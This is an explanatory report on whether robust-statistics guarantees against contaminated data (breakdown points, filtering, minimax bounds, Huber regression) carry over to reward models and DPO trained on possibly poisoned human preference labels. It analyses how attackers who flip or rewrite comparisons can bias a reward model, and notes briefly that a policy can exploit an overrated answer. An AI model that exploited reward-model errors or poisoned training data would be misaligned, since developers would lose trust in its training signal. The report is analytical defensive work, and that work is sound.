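# Do Data-Contamination Guarantees Carry Over to High-Dimensional Reward Learning?

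## What do contamination guarantees promise, and what is reward learning?

Robust statistics, a field that dates to the 1960s, studies estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. Its typical result is a guarantee that if at most a fraction ε of the data is wrong, the estimate is off by at most a stated amount, whatever the bad data look like. Reward learning is a much newer practice from machine learning. People compare pairs of outputs, a neural network learns from their choices to score outputs as people would, and another model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. People make mistakes when they compare, and someone with access to the data could add deliberate ones, so a guarantee against bad data would be useful. But it is unclear whether the existing guarantees apply, because most concern far simpler objects than neural networks.

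### The mean and the median

Suppose a thermometer takes a thousand readings in a room at 20 degrees, with errors that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of one degree. The mean of these readings is typically within about 0.03 degrees of the truth. If an attacker replaces ten readings, 1% of the data, with the value 1,020, the sum rises by about 10,000 and the mean rises by about 10, to 30 degrees. If the ten false readings are a million degrees each, the mean is about 10,020. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that even a single outlier can shift the mean by an unlimited amount.

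The median, the middle reading in sorted order, hardly moves. Ten replacements shift it most when they replace readings below the middle with readings above it. The median then becomes the reading that was ten places higher, at the 51st percentile of the clean data instead of the 50th. On a bell curve those percentiles are 0.025 standard deviations apart, so the median shifts by 0.025 degrees, whether the fake readings are 25 degrees or a million. Chance alone would put the median of a thousand clean readings off by about 0.04 degrees.

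More readings shrink the chance error but not the 0.025. A better estimator can't eliminate it either. Diakonikolas and Kane show why using two bell curves whose means differ by an amount proportional to ε. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can add different junk to each curve so that the two mixtures are identical. Even with unlimited data, no method can tell which curve the clean data came from, so any method must err by order ε on at least one of them. Guarantees in this field therefore tend to have two terms, one that shrinks as the number of data points n grows and one that depends on ε and remains however large n gets.

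The size of the lasting term depends on the assumptions about the clean data. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the best achievable error is of order ε for a Gaussian, ε√log(1/ε) for distributions with tails as light as a Gaussian's, and √ε if only a bound on the variance is known. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 standard deviations. Without any assumptions there is no guarantee, because the adversary might delete a few rare points that contain the information about the mean.

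### What the adversary may do

The oldest model of bad data is Huber contamination, which comes from the statistician Peter Huber. In it, the data come from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q can be any distribution. The adversary picks Q without seeing the sample and can only add bad points. In a sample of n points, the number of bad ones varies by chance around εn. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) contrasts this with stronger models, which put a fixed cap on the number.

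Under total-variation contamination, the data can come from any distribution within ε of P, where the distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) explains that the adversary can then remove clean probability mass as well as add bad mass.

In strong contamination, the adversary looks at n clean data points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that this is harder to withstand than Huber's version because the adversary reacts to the actual sample and can remove good points. The thermometer example used strong contamination. A Huber adversary with the same 1% could only add bad readings on one side, which would move the median to about the 50.5th percentile, a shift of 0.013 degrees, or half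 the shift in that example.

The choice of contamination model matters fairly little for estimation. According to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, the best achievable rates are usually the same across all three models, and the differences appear in hypothesis testing. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove more generally that any procedure that withstands an adversary who must commit in advance can also withstand the matching adversary who sees the sample, provided one collects more data and runs the procedure on a random subsample. The larger sample must be on the order of the fourth power of the original, so a procedure that needs a thousand points would need something like a trillion. The result settles the question in principle, but it won't help anyone with a fixed dataset.

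Other contamination models restrict which part of a record can be corrupted. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) assumes that the inputs are clean and only the responses can be corrupted. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that preference labels flip at random, with a probability that depends on the example, and includes no adversary.

Names for contamination models are unreliable in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2026) both use Huber's name for their setting, but both let the attacker inspect the dataset and rewrite up to a fraction ε of it, which is strong contamination. Their positive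 results are unaffected, because they hold against a stronger adversary than the name suggests.

Some papers measure corruption by a cumulative amount instead of a fraction. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) measure how far the corruption shifts the expected value of the action taken (its immediate reward plus the value of what follows) at each step of each recorded episode. They add up these shifts to get ζ, so many small distortions can count as much as a few large ones. To compare ζ with a fraction, they divide it by the total number of steps, which gives ε = ζ/(nH) for n episodes of H steps each. If a constant share of the data is bad, ζ grows in proportion to n, so an error term proportional to ζ/n doesn't shrink with more data.

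Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead let the attacker flip up to K labels. Dividing K by the number of comparisons gives ε, so with 100,000 comparisons, K = 1,000 means ε = 1%.

### A bounded estimate can still be useless

The classical measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For large samples, the breakdown point is 0% for the mean and 50% for the median, standard values cited in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024).

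A high breakdown point guarantees very little. Suppose the attacker replaces 490 of the thousand thermometer readings. The median has not broken down, because the attacker still can't make its error arbitrarily large. But the attacker can push it to the 99th percentile of the clean readings, 2.3 degrees too high, which is a larger error than a single clean reading picked at random would usually have. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 7 never breaks down. And if the unknown quantity lies between 0 and 1 by definition, an infinite error is impossible.

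In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) ask what fraction of the data an adversary must change to move an estimate by a chosen finite amount η. They also ask how far the estimate can move when m points change. Letting η go to infinity in the first question recovers the classical definition of the breakdown point.

The guarantees that matter most for reward learning concern worst-case error. An estimator's worst-case error is its largest error over every clean distribution in the assumed family and every contamination the model allows. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) shows that, for the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, the minimax squared error is of the order of 1/n or ε², whichever is larger. Corruption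 therefore adds little to the error while ε is below 1/√n, which is about a hundred bad readings in ten thousand. Above that threshold, ε determines the order of the error, and more data of the same quality does not reduce it.

Chen and colleagues also show that an error guarantee implies a breakdown guarantee, but not the reverse. If an estimator's error stays within δ at contamination ε, then an adversary must corrupt at least a fraction ε of the data to move the estimate by an amount of order δ. Their counterexample is the estimator that takes the median of each coordinate separately. It has a high breakdown point, but its worst-case error grows with the dimension, even though this growth is avoidable.

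### From comparisons to a policy

Reward learning is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to these preferences. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and remains the main tool where quality is a matter of judgement.

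A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. What ties the scores to the human choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

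The reward model is trained to assign the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and training minimises the average over the dataset. If the model scores the chosen answer three points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05. If the label is flipped, the loss for the same scores is about 3.05, and training pushes the two scores strongly towards each other. The loss doesn't distinguish a flipped label from an honest but unusual judgement, because under the Bradley–Terry model an answer with a three-point lead still loses about one time in twenty.

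The language model now becomes the policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions. Training adjusts it to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score too hard ends up exploiting its errors. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Yang and colleagues prove their guarantees for this version.

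The datasets are large by the standards of robust statistics but small relative to the size of the networks. Lambert reports that early datasets typically had roughly 100,000 prompts with comparisons, and that Tülu 3, a more recent open recipe, uses about a million preference pairs. If one per cent of those pairs were mislabelled, about 10,000 labels would be wrong.

### Tabular and linear decision problems

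Most theorems about corrupted data in reinforcement learning concern Markov decision processes (MDPs). An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. An episode lasts H steps. A tabular MDP has a finite number of states, S, and actions, A, and the learner keeps a separate entry for each of the S × A state-action pairs. A linear MDP replaces the table with d features φ(s, a), which the learner knows in advance. The expected reward, φ(s, a)·θ, and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of these features. A tabular MDP is the special case in which each pair has its own feature, so d = SA.

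Theorems usually bound the suboptimality gap, which is how much less true reward the learned policy earns on average than a comparison policy. Mandal and colleagues bring human preferences into this setting. Their annotators compare two whole trajectories, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of preferring one over the other based on their total rewards.

RLHF for language models is simpler than this because there are usually no transitions to learn. The prompt is the state, the entire answer is the action, and the episode then ends. But there are far too many possible answers to list in a table, and the learner isn't given a set of features, which makes the problem harder.

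### What carrying over would take

A guarantee about means, tables or linear models applies to a neural reward model only if its assumptions hold for the network. The last layer of a reward model is linear, since it takes a weighted sum of features, the numbers in the network's final hidden layer. But Zhang and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues both assume that the features are known and fixed. Training a reward model normally changes the layers that produce the features, so corrupted comparisons can alter the features as well as the weights on them. Ye and colleagues don't assume linearity, but they need the learner's class of functions to contain both the true value function and the result of a one-step update applied to any candidate. Yang and colleagues prove their bounds for policies that are log-linear in fixed features, and offer only preliminary experiments on small nonlinear policies.

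The bound also has to be informative at realistic sizes. A bound that exceeds the worst possible error is vacuous, even if it is correct. One of Zhang and colleagues' guarantees is informative only when ε is at most ξ, a number that measures how well the data cover the least-represented direction among the features. If the feature vectors have length at most one, ξ can't exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features. Even if the theorem applied to a reward model with 4,096 frozen features, a common width for a language model's hidden layer, it would be informative only for corruption of at most 0.024%, or 24 bad comparisons in 100,000. An error rate of 1% is about forty times that limit. A better proof could not remove the dependence on d entirely, because the same paper uses the tabular case to derive a lower bound that grows with d.

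Finally, the theorem has to limit the error that matters for the policy. Many regression guarantees control the average error over the data. Zhang and colleagues bound the policy's loss by twice the number of steps times the *largest* error over all states and actions, which can be much greater than the average. For example, suppose a reward model scores every answer to a prompt correctly except one, which the starting model writes once in 10,000 tries and the reward model overrates by five points. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.05. But if all the other answers are equally good and β is 0.5, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives the overrated answer about 69% of the time.

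## Does robust estimation get worse as the dimension grows?

At each step of training a reward model, the optimiser computes a gradient (a small change to the parameters) for every comparison in the batch and updates the model using the average. If some comparisons are corrupt, that average is a contaminated mean with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a good robust estimator of a mean can be used to build robust methods for many other learning problems, including linear regression. If estimating a mean went badly in high dimensions, harder problems would probably go badly too.

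The standard test case is a Gaussian in d dimensions with an unknown centre and a standard deviation of one in every direction. The error of an estimate is its straight-line distance from the true centre. On clean data, the mean of n samples has an error of about √(d/n), because each of the d coordinates is off by about 1/√n and the squared errors add up. In this example, d = 4,096, the hidden-layer width used earlier, and ε = 1%.

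### Medians in many dimensions

In one dimension, the median's error is of order ε. The obvious generalisation takes the median of each coordinate separately, but an adversary can shift every coordinate by about ε at once by placing bad points far out along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1). The total error is then about ε√d, or 0.64. *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median* (Chen and Tyler, 2002) gives the exact worst-case error under Huber contamination with unlimited data as √d·Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))), where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile into a number of standard deviations. At these values it is 0.81, compared with 0.013 for a single coordinate.

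The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In effect, each data point pulls on the estimate with one unit of force, however far away it is, so moving an outlier further away doesn't strengthen its pull. But in high dimensions the clean points are all far away too, and nearly all of them lie almost perpendicular to the direction of the outliers. If the estimate moves a distance s towards a cluster of outliers, the clean points pull it back with an average force of only about s/√d. Averaged over the whole dataset, the outliers pull with a force of ε. The two forces balance when s is about ε√d, which is again 0.64.

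John Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median in 1975. A plane (in d dimensions, a hyperplane) through a candidate point splits the data in two. The point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any such plane leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Because it must be central in every direction, an adversary can't accumulate small errors across thousands of coordinates. Chen and Tyler's formula for its worst-case error on a Gaussian is Φ⁻¹((1+ε)/(2(1−ε))), which doesn't contain d. At ε = 1% the error is 0.025, whether d is 4 or 4,000. That is about twice the lower bound for any estimator that shifts along with the data.

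So the damage from contamination need not grow with the dimension. But finding the Tukey median is NP-hard in general: no known method keeps the running time manageable as d grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative that reaches the same order of error by taking one-dimensional medians along a fine grid of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d (for scale, 2^4,096 has 1,234 digits).

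The result also depends on the shape of the clean data. Chen and Tyler analyze independent Cauchy coordinates, whose tails are so heavy that no mean exists. For this data, the Tukey median's worst-case error does grow with √d, reaching 2.0 at the same d and ε, while the coordinate-wise median's error is only 1.0. Chen and Tyler conjecture that no estimator that shifts along with the data can avoid this growth.

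### Breakdown points that shrink with the dimension

Much of the older literature measured robustness by breakdown points, and by that measure robust estimation looked hopeless in high dimensions. Maronna (1976), in *Robust M-Estimators of Multivariate Location and Scatter*, studied estimators that give less weight to points far from the centre, relative to a spread that the same procedure estimates from the data. The standard versions have a breakdown point of at most 1/(d+1). Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found the same ceiling for various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest. At d = 4,096 the ceiling is 0.024%, or 39 bad points in 160,000.

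Breakdown in Maronna's case comes mainly from having to estimate the spread. If the covariance is known in advance, a suitable estimator of this type can have a breakdown point of one half for the centre in any dimension. Duembgen and Tyler traced the breakdown of such estimators of spread to contamination concentrated near low-dimensional subspaces, so an adversary has to arrange the bad points in this way to cause it.

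For a Gaussian mean, the limit on corruption is half the data, according to *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026), because beyond it two different means can produce the same corrupted data. The problem itself therefore does not force a limit of 1/(d+1). Donoho and Gasko's generalisation of the median, which follows Tukey's idea, tolerates corruption of up to a third of the data when the clean data are symmetric, but the guarantee for arbitrary data is only 1/(d+1).

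The coordinate-wise median has a higher breakdown point than the Tukey median (one half versus one third). But Chen and Tyler show that for Gaussian data in more than four dimensions, the Tukey median has the smaller worst-case error, even with 24% contamination.

### Why bad points can hide

Cleaning data by removing points that are too far from the rest fails in 4,096 dimensions. A typical point of a standard Gaussian is √d = 64 from the centre, and nearly all points are between 62 and 66 away. An adversary can therefore place 1% of the data at a single point at distance 64, which moves the mean by 0.64. The bad points are at an ordinary distance from the centre, so removing everything at that distance would remove the clean data as well.

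If the adversary instead scatters the bad points at distance 64 in random directions, they may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but they do little harm. With 1,600 bad points among 160,000, their effects mostly cancel and the mean moves by about 0.016. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a robust method only needs to find groups of outliers that shift the mean in the same direction, not every outlier.

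Such groups noticeably increase the variance. If a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction, so they add about δ²/ε to the variance along it. In the example, they add 41 to a variance that should be 1. Even a shift of 0.1 would double the variance. A computer can quickly find the direction of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

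### The filtering algorithm

In 2016 two groups of computer scientists published the first efficient algorithms for this problem whose error barely grew with the dimension or did not grow at all. The version that people use most is called filtering. For Gaussian data with known covariance, it runs as follows:

1. Discard any points absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and find the direction of largest variance.
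3. If the variance in that direction is close enough to 1 (within a constant times ε log(1/ε)), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian tail would contain, remove all of them, and go back to step 2.

In the example, the bad points are at 64 along the suspicious direction and the clean ones are within about 5 of zero, so a single pass removes all the bad points. A cleverer adversary would place bad points along several directions at moderate distances, and removing them would take more passes.

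The filter throws away some clean data, but the proof shows that fewer than a third of the points removed in any pass are clean. Each pass therefore leaves the dataset closer to the clean one.

The guarantee requires the clean data to be stable. A set of points is (ε, δ)-stable if deleting any ε share of it leaves the mean within δ of the true mean and the variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. Roughly, removing a small group of clean points can't change the mean or variance too much. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, under this condition, if the corrupted data's variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, its mean is within a constant times (δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean.

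Let D be the distance between the mean of the surviving clean points and the mean of the bad ones. A gap of D between two groups with shares 1−ε and ε adds ε(1−ε)D² to the variance along the line joining their means. Stability means that the clean points already account for nearly all of the allowed variance of 1. This leaves only about λ + δ²/ε for the gap, so D is at most of order √(λ/ε) + δ/ε. The bad points move the overall mean by εD, which gives the bound. The stopping rule in step 3 works because low variance in every direction guarantees that the error in the mean is within this bound, even if many bad points are still in the data.

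If we assume only that the variance is bounded, we cannot compare the data against a Gaussian tail. A randomised filter instead takes the ε fraction of points farthest out along the suspicious direction and removes each with probability proportional to its squared distance. On average, it removes at least as many bad points as good ones.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) report in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that a naive implementation of their filter removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios because the proof's thresholds were so cautious. In synthetic tests after they tuned the thresholds, the filter's error stayed close to ordinary sampling error as the dimension rose into the hundreds, while the error of every earlier method grew. For comparison, they quote Huber's 1997 complaint that the robust regression methods then available seemed impractical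 even for a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### What efficient algorithms can reach

The best possible errors given earlier for each kind of clean data do not depend on the dimension. The table adds what is needed to reach them at ε = 1% and d = 4,096. All figures omit constants, and the sample sizes also omit logarithmic factors.

| Clean data | Best error | Value | Samples needed | Does an efficient algorithm reach it? |
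|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε | 0.01 | d/ε², or 41 million | Yes under Huber contamination, probably not under strong contamination |
| Tails as light as a Gaussian's, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | d/ε², or 41 million | Yes |
| Variance bounded in every direction | √ε | 0.1 | d/ε, or 410,000 | Yes |

The "yes" in the first row became practical only fairly recently. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, reach error of order ε in a running time close to the time it takes to read the data. Their algorithm filters along many directions at once, then separately handles the few that still look suspicious with a method that needs more computation. A dataset of 41 million points in 4,096 dimensions contains about 170 billion numbers, and reading them is a small job by the standards of language-model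 training, so computing power isn't the bottleneck here.

The evidence for "probably not" is a statistical-query lower bound. A statistical-query algorithm has access only to averages over the data, not to individual points. It can obtain the average of any function with values between −1 and 1, correct to within a tolerance τ. Averaging over about 1/τ² samples gives this accuracy, so a very small tolerance corresponds to a very large dataset. The number of queries is a proxy for running time. Filtering can be done with such queries because it uses variances and the share of points beyond a cutoff. Many standard optimisation methods can also be done this way.

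The proof of a lower bound uses data whose signal lies in a single hidden direction. The data are exactly Gaussian in every other direction. In the hidden direction, the adversary arranges the bad points so that the first m moments (the mean, variance, skewness and so on) match those of a Gaussian centred at zero. Any summary built from those moments is then the same as it would be on clean data centred at zero, even though the true centre is elsewhere. Because the signal could lie in any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, a statistical-query algorithm must either make a number of queries exponential in some power of d, or use a tolerance so fine that it corresponds to a sample size of d raised to a multiple of m.

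*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) introduced this method to robust statistics. It shows that under strong contamination, no algorithm of this kind can improve on an error of order ε√log(1/ε) in polynomial time, although better estimates exist. These bounds don't rely on an unproven conjecture, but they cover only one class of algorithms, and a method that used fine details of individual points could in principle beat them. The loss is also small. At ε = 1%, the factor √log(1/ε) is about 2.1.

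In other problems, fast algorithms fall much further short of the accuracy the data allow. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, consider a weak adversary who can only hide data points, each with a probability of at most ε that may depend on its value. With enough data and unlimited computing time, the error can go to zero. But for small ε, a statistical-query algorithm that aims for an error of ε/k needs either exponentially many queries or a number of samples equal to d raised to a power that grows roughly as k².

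The assumption of known covariance matters more for reward learning. The usual theory assumes the covariance is known, so that the data can be rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction. A developer doesn't know what covariance a reward model's features would have without contamination. According to the 2018 paper on practical filtering, robustly estimating an unknown covariance takes about d²/ε² samples, which is 168 billion at these values.

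### How much data the guarantees need

With enough samples, the error from contamination doesn't grow with the dimension d, but the number of samples needed does. A good robust estimator has total error of order √(d/n) + ε, where n is the number of samples and ε is the fraction that is contaminated. The sampling term √(d/n) falls to the level of ε only when n reaches d/ε².

Preference datasets contain far fewer than 41 million comparisons. With 160,000 samples the sampling error is 0.16, sixteen times ε, and with a million it is still 0.064. Robust methods can still help. With 160,000 samples, the plain mean under the clustered attack is off by about 0.66, of which 0.64 comes from the attack, so an ideal robust method would remove about three quarters of the error. The attack does more damage than sampling noise once ε√d exceeds √(d/n), which happens above n = 1/ε², or 10,000 samples, the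 same threshold as in one dimension. Between 10,000 and 41 million samples, a robust estimator can help a great deal, but sampling noise determines its accuracy. Typical preference datasets lie in this range, if one counts only the 4,096 features of the last layer.

For a whole network, d/ε² is far larger. A model with 8 billion parameters has gradients with 8 billion coordinates, so d/ε² is 80 trillion when ε = 0.01.

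That calculation may be much too pessimistic, because it assumes equal variance in all directions. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) points out that the sharp rates depend on the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any single direction. For the standard Gaussian, the effective rank is d. Suppose instead that the second-largest direction has half the variance of the largest, the third has a third, and so on. The effective rank of 4,096 features is then about 9, and the sample requirement drops from 41 million to about 90,000. A typical clean point is also only three times the largest standard deviation from the centre, instead of 64 times, so the adversary's points must be closer to the centre to go undetected.

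If a reward model's features or gradients are this uneven, effective rank matters more than d. However, according to the same paper, there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for the multivariate trimmed mean, which attains the optimal rate in terms of effective rank, and the efficient coordinate-wise estimators have errors that grow with the dimension.

### What happens when the sample is too small

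Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested the algorithms with far fewer samples than the theory requires. In one experiment, they drew 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% of them corrupt, and averaged the results over five runs. The plain mean had an error of 2.47, compared with 13.49 for the standard filter and 20.81 for quantum entropy scoring, a related method that scores outliers using all directions instead of only the top one.

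The stopping rule was at fault. The standard code stops when the largest variance falls below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 10%. But with as many dimensions as points, the largest variance of even clean data is about 4, because chance alone makes the variance large in some of the 500 directions. The filter could never reach the threshold, so it kept deleting points until very few were left.

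Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with one based on (1 + √(d/n))², plus a margin for chance. The filter's error fell to 1.07 and entropy scoring's fell to 1.04. The mean of the 450 or so clean points would have an error of about 1.05, so both methods had removed essentially all of the corruption's effect.

The same fault would appear at the scale of a preference dataset. With 4,096 features and 160,000 clean samples, the largest variance is about 1.35, while the standard threshold at ε = 1% is 1.14, so an off-the-shelf filter would start deleting good data. The threshold becomes valid only at around 900,000 samples. Regression has its own difficulties when there are few observations per parameter.

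The experiments on language-model embeddings are closer to reward learning, and they are less encouraging. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use the word "field" for farmland and 400 that use it for an area of study. They extracted the word's vectors, which have 384 to 768 dimensions, from four small language models and tried to estimate the mean of the farmland vectors after mixing in some of the others. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the mean of the clean vectors on all four models, but only with the corrected threshold and an extra rule that stopped it once it had removed twice the expected share of outliers. The ordinary filter failed badly even with the corrected threshold. It also did much worse than the plain mean when the farmland vectors had nothing mixed in.

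The likely reason is again the covariance. Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, and the filter treats that natural variation as a sign of tampering. In a test on synthetic data with three equal clean groups, several robust methods got much worse as contamination rose. Anderson and Phillips suggest the methods may have been deleting an entire group. This would be a serious failure for preference data, since a group of annotators with unusual but sincere views could look just like an attack.

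### The cost of not knowing ε

All the numbers so far are for a known ε, but nobody who collects preferences knows exactly what share of them is wrong. This hardly matters for the estimate itself. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, note that a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the optimal error, of order √(d/n) + ε, without ε as an input.

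The trouble starts when one asks how accurate the estimate is. A confidence set is a region that contains the true mean with a stated probability, such as 95%, whatever the bad data look like. If ε is known, the best achievable diameter is of the same order as the error, √(d/n) + ε, which is 0.17 for 160,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if one knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best diameter is of order

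1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

Ignoring constants, that is about 1.0 at the same values, which is larger than the 0.64 by which the clustered attack moves an unprotected mean. Using 41 million samples reduces the 1.0 only to about 0.8.

Clean data don't help much either. With ε = 0 the second term vanishes, but the first remains, because the set has to allow for contamination that might have occurred. A clean sample centred at one point can look almost exactly like a 5%-contaminated sample centred somewhere else, and an honest confidence set must include both centres. Shrinking the first term to 0.16, the ordinary sampling error for 160,000 points, would take something like 10¹⁷ samples per dimension. A developer could thus have an accurate robust estimate and still be unable to show from the data that it is accurate. (Not knowing ε causes a different problem in offline reinforcement learning,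 where it limits what a learner can achieve and not only what it can certify.)

Computing the optimal confidence set also takes time exponential in d, because it combines one-dimensional bounds in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that to get the diameter down to order 1/√m, a statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a sample size of d raised to a multiple of m. They also give an algorithm that roughly matches this limit. It starts from a robust estimate and checks whether some reweighting of the data has the same first m moments as a Gaussian centred there. Halving the diameter requires quadrupling m, which raises the required sample size to its fourth power.

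## Does it help that only the preference labels are wrong?

Fitting a reward model is a regression problem in which the model learns to predict a label (the annotator's choice) from an input (the prompt and the two answers). A tired annotator can get the label wrong but doesn't change the input, whereas an attacker who contributes whole records controls both. Wrong labels alone should therefore do less harm. How much less depends mostly on whether the errors are related to the inputs.

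The theory is most complete for linear regression, where the label is a number, y = x·β + noise, with d known features x and unknown weights β. Preference labels take only two values, which changes some of the conclusions.

### Huber's estimator with few observations per parameter

Least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared residuals, the gaps between labels and predictions. One label that is off by a million can ruin the fit. Peter Huber's alternative squares small residuals but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. Once a bad label's residual passes a threshold, moving the label further away doesn't increase its influence on the estimate.

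With one parameter and plenty of data, the worst-case variance of Huber's estimator is 1/I, where I is the Fisher information under the least informative noise that contamination ε allows. Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. If the clean noise has variance 1, I is 1 without contamination, 0.94 at ε = 1% and 0.67 at ε = 10%. This worst-case variance is finite for any ε below 100%.

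Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, worked out what happens when the number of parameters grows along with the data, so that there are always m observations per parameter. They assume Gaussian inputs and an adversary who can choose only the distribution of the noise. The worst-case variance is then

1/(I − 1/m),

and it is infinite once m·I is at most 1. (These variances are per weight and multiplied by n, so that 1 is the value for clean data and a single parameter.)

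The 1/m appears because all the weights are estimated from the same labels. For any one weight, the errors in the other weights act as extra noise. If each weight has variance v, this extra noise has variance v/m, which raises the total noise variance from 1 to 1 + v/m. So v must satisfy v = (1/I)(1 + v/m), and solving for v gives the formula. When m·I is 1 or less, the equation has no positive solution, because the errors in the weights keep amplifying one another.

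With two observations per parameter, the worst-case variance is 2 on clean data, 3.4 at ε = 5%, 5.8 at 10%, 13.9 at 15% and 136 at 18.75%, and it becomes infinite at 19.2%. Donoho and Montanari simulated this case with 500 observations and 250 parameters, placing the bad noise at ±μ. At ε = 5%, the standard error was 1.87 for μ = 5 and 1.84 for μ = 100, so more extreme outliers did not increase the error. At ε = 18.75%, the same change in μ raised it from 3.5 to 37.9. The higher figure is well above the theoretical ceiling of 11.7 (the square root of 136), probably because the number of bad points varies by chance. In a sample of 500, their share would exceed the 19.2% limit about four times in ten.

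This effect hardly matters for a linear layer on fixed features. With 160,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, m is 39, and the worst-case variance at ε = 1% is 1.10 instead of 1.07. Even at m = 5, the ratio Huber recalled crystallographers recommending, the estimator breaks down only at about 46% contamination.

The theorem requires m to be greater than 1, so it does not apply to a whole neural network with more parameters than data. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters and a million comparisons has m = 0.000125. The theorem therefore implies neither that such networks are fragile nor that they are safe. It also covers only Huber's estimators, and Donoho and Montanari note that other estimators could be far more robust where Huber's break down.

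The theorem assumes that the noise is equally large for every input. This is unrealistic for preferences, since people agree about some pairs of answers and are split on others. *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (Zhou, Venkataramanan and Zou, 2026) lets the size of the noise depend on the inputs, but still requires more observations than parameters. Huber's estimator stays centred on the true weights if the noise is symmetric, but can shift towards the features that control the size of the noise if it is lopsided. Least squares does not shift as long as the noise averages zero, so the bias here comes from Huber's protection against outliers.

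### What clean inputs gain

Suppose now that the adversary can see each input and choose the bad label to suit it. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* compares this with the case where the adversary can corrupt the inputs as well. The clean inputs are Gaussian and the noise has standard deviation σ. If both inputs and labels can be corrupt, the best achievable error in the weights is of order

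σ(√(d/n) + ε),

the same form as for a mean. If every input is clean and each label is corrupt with probability ε, the best achievable error is of order

σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e is 2.718, the base of the natural logarithm. The second term now shrinks as n grows, so with unlimited data the error goes to zero even if ε stays at 10%.

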